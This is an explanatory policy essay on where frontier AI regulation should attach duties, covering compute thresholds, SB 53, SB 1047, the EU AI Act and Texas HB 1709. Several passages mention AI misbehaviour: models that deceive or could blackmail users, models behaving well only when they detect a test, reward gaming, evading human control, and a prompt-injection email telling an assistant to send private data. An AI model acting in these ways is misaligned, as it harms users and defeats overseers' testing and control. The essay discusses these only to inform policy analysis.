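# What a frontier AI regulator should govern: uses, models, developers or the development process

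## What a regulatory target is and where in an AI model's life a rule can apply

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability. These models write text and software, answer questions in most fields and carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies train them. A law's regulatory target is the thing, person or activity to which it attaches duties. A legislature might target the hospital that uses an AI model to rank patients, the model itself, the company that trained it, or the training process. The choice determines who has to comply and when, because a duty on training would apply long before a duty on hospitals.

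Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on the subject in 2023, distinguished two meanings of "frontier." It can refer to models at or beyond the current cutting edge, a threshold that moves as the field advances. It can also refer to any model above some level of risk, which over time includes models far behind the most advanced ones. Anderljung and co-authors used the second meaning in a 2023 proposal. Toner and Fist preferred the first because they considered it a more workable basis for a rule.

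### The stages of a model's life

The US standards agency NIST divides the life of an AI system into seven stages, from planning and data collection through building, checking and deployment to operation and use (*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, 2026). NIST meant the stages for AI systems in general. For frontier models, it helps to add the purchase of chips at the start and to separate the period when a developer uses its own model and nobody else can.

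A rule can first apply when a developer, the company that trains the original model, buys specialised processors or rents time on them from a cloud company. Because few firms run clusters large enough for frontier training, Toner and Fist thought it fairly easy to place rules on those firms. One possible rule is a know-your-customer check, in which the provider establishes who is renting a very large amount of computing power and has the customer attest to its plans. Toner and Fist also warned that heavy rules might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which are harder to monitor. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes compute providers as possible securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers, and notes that they also run finished models for users. They could therefore continue keeping records after a model's release, though monitoring individual queries intrudes on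 privacy far more than logging a training run.

Developers train a model in stages. In the first and largest, pre-training, software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts text well. Later stages include fine-tuning on selected examples. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the European Union's AI Act but do not bind the courts, treat a model's life as beginning with the large pre-training run. Whatever the same company does to the model afterwards is part of that life and does not create a new model. Developers reserve computing power well ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. It also expects them to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the Act's threshold for extra duties,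 which can happen before training starts.

Testing involves more people: the developer's staff, outside evaluators and government bodies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has voluntary agreements with five companies to evaluate models before public release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a compulsory version, in which companies would first share their test results and regulators might later decide whether a high-risk model can be released. It also allows for evaluations during the training run as well as after it, so testing is better thought of as running alongside the other stages than as falling between two of them.

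Internal use is a developer's use of its own model, before or without offering it to outsiders. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, a programming tool that a company like Anthropic can connect to its private code and infrastructure to speed up its own software work. This stage is hard to regulate. Internal models have no release dates and a developer can retrain and reconfigure them continuously, so there may be no obvious moment to require a test. Outsiders also see very little of internal use, because it lacks the signals that a public release produces. Laws also differ on whether they cover internal use.

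Release means making the model available outside the company. The developer may sell it as a service and keep the weights on its own computers, or it may publish the weights for anyone to download. Legal definitions differ. California's 2025 statute on frontier developers, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access given mainly for development or evaluation. The European term is "placing on the market", which the European Commission's *General FAQ* interprets to include use in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. A company could therefore place a model on the market in Europe without deploying it under California's definition.

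After release, other companies adapt the model, for example by fine-tuning it on medical records or legal contracts. The Commission treats such a modifier as the provider of a new model only when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute, so nearly all modifiers avoid that status. The deployer is the person or organisation, such as a hospital ward or a bank screening loan applications, that then uses the resulting system for a task. The particular people whom an error could hurt become identifiable only at this stage.

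Monitoring continues for as long as anyone uses the model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, recommended a government system for reporting harmful events, modeled on those for aircraft incidents and vaccine reactions. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. But developers cannot see everything, and those who publish a model's weights may know little about who runs it or why.

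### Triggers and duties

A law has a trigger, which is the test that decides whether the law applies, and a duty, which is what the law requires once it does. The two are easy to confuse, but they can concern different things.

SB 53 can be described as a law about models or about developers, because its trigger concerns a model and many of its duties concern the company. The statute covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A covered developer may not retaliate against employees responsible for safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. This protection extends to dangers from the company's smaller models, because the whistleblower chapter refers to foundation models without setting a minimum size. A covered developer that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the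 previous calendar year must also publish and follow a framework that addresses, among other things, its internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. It must also send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

A trigger can also combine several tests, and its scope then depends on whether a model must meet all of them or only one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* traces the drafts of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 draft covered models above 10^26 operations *or* with similar performance to models of that size, so the second test added newer models that reached that performance with less compute. The final text covered original models above 10^26 operations *and* above 100 million dollars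 in training cost. It would have excluded more models above the compute threshold as falling computing prices brought their training cost below 100 million dollars.

### Scope questions and kinds of threshold

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) divide the choice of target into four questions: what a law should regulate, who must comply, where it applies and when it applies. Lawyers call these material, personal, territorial and temporal scope. The AI Act's territorial scope, for example, includes companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market.

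Schuett and colleagues think deciding what to regulate is particularly hard. A definition that is too narrow misses dangerous systems, and one that is too wide burdens harmless ones. Nobody can draw the line exactly, so a cautious legislature will choose a wider definition than a permissive one. The definition must also still work as the technology changes, and developers must be able to tell that a law covers them before they have to comply. It therefore has to suit the stage at which a duty applies. Capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training, for example, so it makes little sense to impose a duty before training on models "that have" a certain capability.

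Most laws use a threshold to decide what to regulate. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple rule that compares a measured quantity with a set value and places anything above that value under more scrutiny. They distinguish four kinds of threshold by the quantity measured.

| Kind of threshold | Example of the quantity | When it is first known |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | At any time, from company records |
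| Cost | Training compute | As an estimate, before training |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | After development |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | After release |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. A law that applies only above a certain number of users cannot sensibly govern how a developer chose its training data, because the developer has already made that choice by the time the model reaches the threshold. Bommasani and colleagues add two more practical tests: how hard the quantity is to measure, and whether anyone outside the company can verify it.

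They class training compute as a cost because it measures the resources used to train a model, not what the model can do. Legislators use it as a proxy for capability. Schuett and colleagues observe that capability is itself only a proxy for risk, so they see compute as a first filter, to be followed by risk assessments.

### How to count training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For a dense model, one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission's guidelines give the usual estimate:

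C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, which are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four. A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for any given token, so using the full parameter count in the formula would overestimate C.

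A developer can also calculate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts any method accurate to within 30 per cent.

Deciding which computing to count is harder. Under the guidelines, a developer counts the computing used for fine-tuning and for generating private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs were used to train the smaller one (distillation). Two equally capable models can therefore have quite different official totals.

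### An example developer

Consider an invented company, the example developer. It spends 2 billion dollars a year on AI research and trains a dense model of 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

The training run would take about twelve weeks on 10,000 H100 chips, at the speed and 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its worked examples. For the next three months, only the company's staff use the model. Then the company sells access to it. A start-up adapts the model to sort hospital patients by urgency, and a hospital starts using the adapted version.

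The model was trained with more than the 10^25 operations above which the AI Act presumes that a model has the highest capabilities, but fewer than SB 53's threshold of 10^26. An error of 30 per cent either way in the model's operation count would not change that. Further training might, because SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) towards the total, but the company would have to add 6.4 × 10^25 operations, nearly twice the original run. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked around fifteen models between the two thresholds and three above the higher one.

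Other triggers would cover the same company at different times. A threshold of 1 billion dollars in annual research spending would cover it before it trained anything. A threshold on commercial users would not cover it during the three months of internal use, when it had no such users. The start-up would become a provider under the Commission's reading only if its adaptation took more than 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which would itself be a frontier-scale training run.

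### Five positions and four questions of fact

Writers on frontier regulation have defended five answers to the question of where the duties should fall:

- Regulate uses, and put the duties on those who apply a model to a task, such as the start-up and the hospital.
- Regulate models, and attach duties to any model past a line of compute or capability.
- Regulate developers, and attach duties to the company as a whole, with a trigger such as its research spending.
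- Regulate the development process, with duties that apply during training and internal use.
- Gather information first, through visibility mechanisms such as registration and incident reports, and choose the target afterwards.

Which answer is best depends largely on four questions of fact:

- Do compute and spending thresholds catch the right models and companies?
- Does serious harm occur before release?
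- Who along the supply chain, from chip provider to deployer, can prevent harm?
- Can a regulator check the facts on which a rule depends?

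## The case for regulating uses

People who favour regulating uses argue that AI does harm in particular settings, such as an emergency ward or a loan office, and that law already governs most of them. A bank that turns down applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk, a formula or a language model ranked them. Medical device rules cover diagnostic software, and fraud is a crime even if a model drafted the email. A legislature that takes this view would amend those laws where AI creates gaps and otherwise leave the companies that train models alone. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) rejects the position but describes its main attraction as giving developers "the freedom to experiment". Gavin Newsom, California's governor, used similar reasoning when he vetoed SB 1047, objecting that the bill ignored whether a system was being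 used in a high-risk setting.

### Whether a model can be safe in itself

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) supplied the theory behind this position in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing the setting in which someone will use it. They wrote that trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things."

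Narayanan and Kapoor give phishing as one example, in which a criminal emails a victim a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should open a file. Because the criminal never shows the model the malicious file, a model that refused every phishing request would also have to refuse ordinary emails, including marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely mostly on defences such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which can check the link or attachment itself. Disinformation is similar, because a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards.

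They extended the argument to biological weapons. They said that information about pathogens was already online, and that the hard steps were obtaining materials, growing cultures and spreading the pathogen. They also said that most of a bioterrorist's questions would look like ordinary biology questions. This argument was based on the models of early 2024, and it weakens as models become better at guiding a novice through laboratory work.

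The essay's claim is narrower than its title, because it is mainly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and models that learn to game their training rewards. They also name exceptions within misuse, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply by the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024), argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor do not call model-level work useless, so the two sides disagree mostly about how much weight to give it.

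The phishing example also depends on the criminal hiding the scheme from the model. An AI agent that finds the victim, writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords can see the whole scheme and could refuse. The criminal could then split the job between several models, which is slower but still possible. So a developer can make the crime less convenient but can't prevent it.

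Engineers sometimes argue for regulating uses because the system around a model limits what the model can do. Jeffrey Snover, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, imagines a system that can answer only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". The system can do nothing else, however capable the model inside it is. That is true, but customers buy frontier models for their breadth, and nobody can confine a programming agent with access to a company's servers to two outputs.

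The case for looking at the setting is much stronger for ordinary errors in professional work. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. A regulator that looked only at the results before sale would have approved it.

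### Institutions and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor now put more weight on institutions. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in announcing a research non-profit called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, say they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. If they are right, rules that try to confine dangerous capabilities to a few companies will not protect anyone for long, and society needs defences that work even when attackers have good models. They call this resilience and consider it the most neglected part of managing AI risk. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) make a related case in *Load-Bearing*. They think operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

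Kapoor and colleagues use "institutional reform" to mean changing the organisations that decide how society absorbs AI. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, leaving clinical trials as the bottleneck. They ask whether regulators could make testing faster, such as by allowing more of it to be done in computer simulations.

Their post is awkward for some supporters of use rules because it criticises people who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed and restrict AI to protect them. One of its examples is bans on AI legal advice, which are use rules. Someone can believe that most of the work of managing AI lies downstream of the developer and still oppose many of the restrictions that legislatures would put on uses.

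### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act has detailed rules for uses of AI, alongside separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. An AI system can qualify as high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex III lists eight areas, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, according to *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Annex I covers AI in products, such as toys and medical devices, that EU law already requires an outside body to check before sale.

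Annex III classifies a system by the purpose for which a company intends it, so a general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because somebody could use it to screen job applicants. A start-up that sells the model for screening becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must manage its risks, check its data, keep technical documentation and design it so that people can oversee it. The employer, as deployer, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent staff to oversee the system. An employer that used a general chatbot to screen applicants on its own initiative would take on the provider's duties.

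Companies do not have to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses. The rules for Annex I products now start on 2 August 2028. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A system already on the market when the rules start will be exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The delay is some evidence that regulating uses is not the easy option, because it requires standards for many kinds of product and a working authority in every member state.

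The same regulation added a ban, applicable since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for that purpose. A provider breaks it by selling a system intended for such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the recitals, the ban should not stop providers from developing the underlying technical capability. The ban is close to a use rule because the harm defines it, but it still requires providers to act. Narayanan and Kapoor had used intimate images as an example of the problem of context, because a model cannot determine whether the person depicted has consented. They still thought that refusing to generate any nudes was a worthwhile tradeoff, but that refusing to write any emails would not be.

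### China's rules for public services

China's main rules on generative AI apply to services. The interim measures that the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued in July 2023 cover anyone offering AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The filing procedure comes from earlier rules on recommendation algorithms, under which providers submit their name, the field of application, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment.

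The duties apply once a company offers a public service, but some of them concern training. Providers must use lawfully sourced data and foundation models, and they are responsible for the content their services generate. A company can therefore train a model and use it internally for as long as it likes without filing under these measures, but once it launches a public service, it is accountable for how it trained the model.

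### Texas HB 1709

In December 2024, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican state representative in Texas, introduced HB 1709, which was close to the opposite extreme from regulating a short list of uses. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the bill would have required developers, distributors and deployers to write risk management plans and algorithmic impact assessments, with an exemption for deployers that counted as small businesses under federal definitions. In *Texas considers sweeping AI legislation*, the law firm Fisher Phillips told employers using covered tools to expect an assessment every six months and to document how the tools had been trained and tested. Meyer (2025), in *Texas legislature to consider tough AI bill*, reported critics' warnings that the bill could stall American progress in AI.

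Capriglione's *H.B. No. 1709* classed an AI system as high-risk if it was "a substantial factor to a consequential decision". According to the text quoted by TCJL, a Texas group that follows liability law, a consequential decision was one with a "material legal, or similarly significant, effect" on a consumer's access to certain services and opportunities, including jobs, banking, insurance, healthcare and education.

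Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that this definition covered many small choices that precede a final decision. Suppose a business advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm selects who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The algorithm has therefore affected their access to employment, and the business would plausibly have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan for its use of the platform. They think even asking a language model to help draft the job description might have counted, if the draft differed meaningfully from what the employer would have written alone. TCJL worried that the platforms could avoid liability only by refusing advertising that used AI.

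That reading is possible but stretched. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the bill as covering anything that *could* have a material effect, while the quoted definition refers to a decision that *has* one. A court might also have found that the choice of audience for an advertisement was not a substantial factor in a hiring decision. And the employer in their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted. A larger company would not have been exempt, though, and Fisher Phillips also considered the definitions broader and vaguer than those in Colorado's AI law. Even if judges would later have narrowed them, the company's lawyers would probably have told it to write the assessment, because that would cost less than testing the definition in court.

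HB 1709 was also in tension with the existing law that use-based regulation relies on. Texas lets insurers consider age, gender and disability when sound actuarial principles support it. The law firm Mitchell Williams warned that the bill contained no matching exemption and would conflict directly with the insurance code. The conflict may have been smaller than the firm feared, because the bill defined algorithmic discrimination as discrimination that already violated state or federal law. Still, a single rule for every sector makes such disputes more likely, and amending the insurance code itself would avoid them.

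HB 1709 never left committee. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, records its last action as a referral on 14 March 2025. By then Capriglione had turned to a replacement, *H.B. No. 149*, which he wrote with Button and colleagues. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June, and it took effect in January 2026. The new law drops the impact assessments for private companies and prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to cause certain harms, including unlawful discrimination and incitement to self-harm. It is much cheaper to comply with but covers less, because an employer whose screening tool accidentally disadvantages one group does not break it.

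### Objections and replies

Ball and Ramakrishnan's most serious objection is that some dangers arise in training, where rules on use do not apply. If a model learns to deceive people, its users generally cannot detect or correct this, and they may even be the victims. Requiring users to manage the risk that an AI system will blackmail them would make little sense.

In partial reply, Narayanan and Kapoor want outside experts to probe models for new attack capabilities, to give defenders early warning, and would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. Another partial reply is Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, which requires the supplier of a component in a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access the system's provider will get. The 2026 amendments added fines for breaches. But hosts and component suppliers are often the companies that trained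 the model, so these measures conflict in part with the idea that developers should have no duties. They also depend on the developer knowing about the flaw, so a supplier cannot tell a hospital about a defect that nobody has looked for.

Another objection is that legislators cannot list uses that nobody can foresee. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect frontier AI to open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, and they worry that a rule written today will freeze current assumptions about how people should work. Supporters can answer that the general law does not need a list, because fraud, negligence and discrimination remain unlawful when someone finds a new way to commit them. Where a law does use a list, officials can update it. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas, so a danger outside those areas would require new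 legislation.

A weakness of general law is that much of it acts after someone has suffered harm. This is tolerable when a court can put the harm right, as with a wrongly refused loan, but it works poorly when an event kills thousands of people or when nobody can find the perpetrator.

Finally, use rules spread the burden over many firms. If 300 hospitals adopted the same triage tool and each had to assess it twice a year, they would produce 600 assessments a year, mostly about one model that none of them trained. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect some firms to give up on AI and others to move every decision about it to senior management. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that economies gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people experiment with it.

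This objection is stronger against HB 1709 than against use-based regulation in general. A hospital already has to check its equipment, and adding AI to those checks costs less than creating a new regime. Repeating some checks across hospitals is also useful, because a tool can work in one hospital and fail in another, as Epic's did. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments could be reasonable when an insurer or bank uses AI to decide claims or loans. They propose duties on large developers as the main way to address frontier risks.

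### The example developer

Under a purely use-based law, the example developer could spend its 2 billion dollars, train its model, use it internally for three months and then sell access to it without any AI-specific duties. Contract, consumer and criminal law would still apply, as they do to any company. The use-based law would cover only the hospital tool, and its duties would fall on the start-up and the hospital. Annex III of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems for triaging emergency patients. If the start-up first sold its tool after 2 December 2027, it would have to document and test the tool, and the hospital would have to supervise it.

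If the tool then ranked elderly patients too low, the hospital would be well placed to notice, because it can see from their records what happened to them. But if the model had learned during training to perform well whenever it detected a test, the start-up's tests and the hospital's checks might both find nothing wrong. The only company able to examine the training run would have no duty to do so.

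## The case for regulating models

Under a purely use-based law, nobody has a duty to look for dangerous capabilities before a model has users. Supporters of regulating models would give that duty to the developer of any model above a set threshold of compute or capability, however customers later use it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) bases the case on three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, released models are hard to keep safe, and models spread quickly. Its 24 authors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, did not agree on everything.

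They were worried about models that could help a non-expert make a biological weapon, carry out catastrophic cyberattacks or evade human control. In 2023 they did not think any existing model was that capable, so the proposal was mainly about later models.

### Three problems

Developers can't fully predict what a model will be able to do. A model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, can improve abruptly. Testing the finished model can miss some of its abilities, because nobody can try every task and users keep finding ways to get better results. For example, people discovered after release that some models solved problems better when told to reason step by step.

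Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues argued in 2023 that these abrupt jumps come mainly from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 80% to 95%. If errors on different digits are independent, the chance of getting all five right rises from 33% to 77%. A test that gives credit only for a perfect answer would show a leap, even though the underlying skill improved gradually. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, and that nobody knows in advance which gradual measure would have predicted the leap. That seems right for a regulator, because a cyberattack that completes most of its steps but not all of them still fails to break in.

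Keeping a released model safe is also difficult. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users have found wordings that get around the refusals. An attacker can also hide instructions in material the model reads. For example, a harmless-looking email might contain instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to send private data to a stranger. And developers can't design safeguards for capabilities they don't know about.

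Anderljung and colleagues accept, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that whether an output is harmful can depend entirely on a context the developer can't see. But they point out that rules on uses work best on organisations that are easy to regulate, such as hospitals and power companies, whereas criminals and hostile governments will not comply with requirements such as impact assessments.

The third problem is how fast models spread. Training an advanced model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, while running one cost far less, so far more people could misuse a model than could build one. Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them online. Competitors also catch up. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind appears to have had a better model. Thieves could also steal a model before its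 developer releases it.

These problems make each other worse. If a developer publishes a model's weights and somebody discovers six months later that the model can design a pathogen, nobody can recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want the duties to start during development, while one company still controls the model.

### The proposed safety standards

A developer would assess each frontier model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. It would do this during and after training, because a training run can last months and someone could steal a half-trained model. Outside experts would then examine the model, with enough access and time to test it properly. The results would determine how the developer could release it.

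| Result of the assessment | Example given by Anderljung and colleagues | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers simple school biology questions | Releases it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that digests scientific literature as well as a person but has no new ideas | Monitors it closely, perhaps for 12 months, and keeps the weights from high-risk parties |
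| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Checks customers' identities, restricts fine-tuning and prohibits some applications |
| Severe risk that safeguards can't reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Does not release it, protects the weights and considers deleting the model |

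An inconclusive assessment would not count as evidence that the model is safe. After release, the developer would repeat a lighter assessment every few months and before any large update. It would also keep the ability to withdraw the model quickly, which might mean not publishing the weights until doing so appeared safe. For the most advanced models, Anderljung and colleagues suggest limiting how far a developer may exceed the compute used for the largest model already known to be safe.

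They considered enforcing these standards through licences, but did not think the models of 2023 justified it. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held licences, and that a regulator dependent on industry for expertise might end up serving industry. A licence to release a model would resemble the approval of a new drug. A licence to develop one would be more unusual, though the United States already requires special certificates for experimental aircraft. The argument for a development licence is that companies use models internally before selling them, so a model can have large effects before any formal release.

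### What a legal definition has to do

Anderljung and colleagues set two main criteria for a legal definition of a frontier model. The definition should cover a model only if there is good reason to think it has sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and developers should be able to tell before training whether a planned model is covered.

The two main criteria conflict, because nobody can reliably know a model's capabilities before it exists. The authors admitted that none of their options was fully satisfying. One was to cover every foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10^26 operations, and perhaps to lower that threshold by formula as training methods improved. Another was to cover any model likely to outperform the best model already shown to be safe. This standard would adjust automatically as regulators learned more, but somebody would have to judge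 whether, say, a new algorithm mattered more than a larger dataset. Some of the authors preferred to define the category by the developer's aim, so that it covered any attempt to exceed existing capabilities.

A compute threshold also has a gap, because a company could publish the weights of a model just below the threshold and somebody else could then train the model past it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest light rules on publishing models trained with as little as a hundredth of the threshold compute.

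### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes several practical advantages of using compute as a trigger for regulation. A developer can estimate compute before training and calculate it before release. In the past, more compute lowered a model's error, and lower error tended to come with greater capability. A developer that used less compute to avoid regulation would get a weaker model if its methods stayed the same, whereas it could tune a model to fail a particular test while losing little capability. The cloud company that rents out the chips can also check the total compute without seeing the training data or the model's design.

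A compute threshold also keeps small firms out of scope without a separate exemption, because training runs above it are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. Few universities or start-ups could pay the larger sum. But as chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies.

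Other measures do better on some of these points. Capability tests, for example, measure the danger more directly, but they are harder to run and come later. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also gives ease of use as the main reason for choosing compute, because it can identify potentially dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

Like Schuett and colleagues, Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter. Compute is correlated with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. For example, if each were 0.8 and nothing else connected the quantities, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5. Under their proposal, a developer whose model exceeded the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine the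 safeguards. The developer might have to protect the weights from the start, but could relax that protection if the tests showed the model to be harmless.

They compare this with pollution control, where US regulators first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then carry out a full assessment. They also think most AI rules should ignore compute, since a small model can discriminate against job applicants or infringe copyright as easily as a large one.

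A compute threshold needs adjusting, and the right direction isn't obvious. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because the same compute then produces a more capable model. Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless is a reason to raise it, and so are better defences in society. The approach also depends on compute continuing to track capability, an assumption that Sara Hooker, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, questioned a year later.

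### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) based who had to report to the federal government on the compute used to train a model. It directed the Commerce Department to set detailed technical conditions for reporting. Until the department did so, the threshold was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

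A company that had crossed the threshold, or planned to, had to report its training plans, its protection against theft, who held the weights and the results of any red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The order did not require red-teaming or better security, but Heim and Koessler thought the reporting requirement would push companies to do both, because an empty report would look irresponsible.

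The order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, whether or not anyone was training a large model on them. At full theoretical speed, a cluster at that limit would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. The government would therefore have known who could quickly train a model using that much computation, as well as who had said they planned to.

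As of July 2024, no company had officially reported a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Heim and Koessler. The rule was meant for future models, and it did not last long enough to show much about how it would work. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

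### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 used the same compute threshold but required much more. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable mass casualties or comparable harm. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or used it in those ways.

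The final bill covered original models above both its compute and cost thresholds. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, it also covered fine-tuned versions of those models if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds, but only the legislature could have changed the cost thresholds.

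*Legal Considerations* says that the cost floor would have excluded nothing at first, because a run above 10^26 operations already cost more than 100 million dollars. Heim and Koessler estimate the cost of such a run at 70 million, which suggests that the floor might have excluded some models immediately. Their figure assumes very efficient use of H100 chips rented at a low price of 1.80 dollars an hour each. At 50% utilisation, the same price gives about 101 million. The bill would have used average market prices and relied on the developer's own reasonable assessment of the cost, so a company near the threshold would have had some room to dispute whether its model was covered.

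In his veto message, Governor Newsom also argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous, but would deal with specialised models through other rules.

### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act is the only one of these three measures still in force. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Training compute is only evidence under the Act, whereas it was the sole test for general-purpose models under the executive order's interim rule.

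Article 52, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*, lets the provider (usually the developer) argue in its notice to the Commission that its model is an exception. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the provider must show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. If so, a developer presumably can't avoid the classification by pointing to good safeguards. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification.

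The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of models above it. The criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a model it has missed. A company that disagrees with its designation can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it has new reasons.

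artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out four duties that follow from the classification. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks arising from the model's development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

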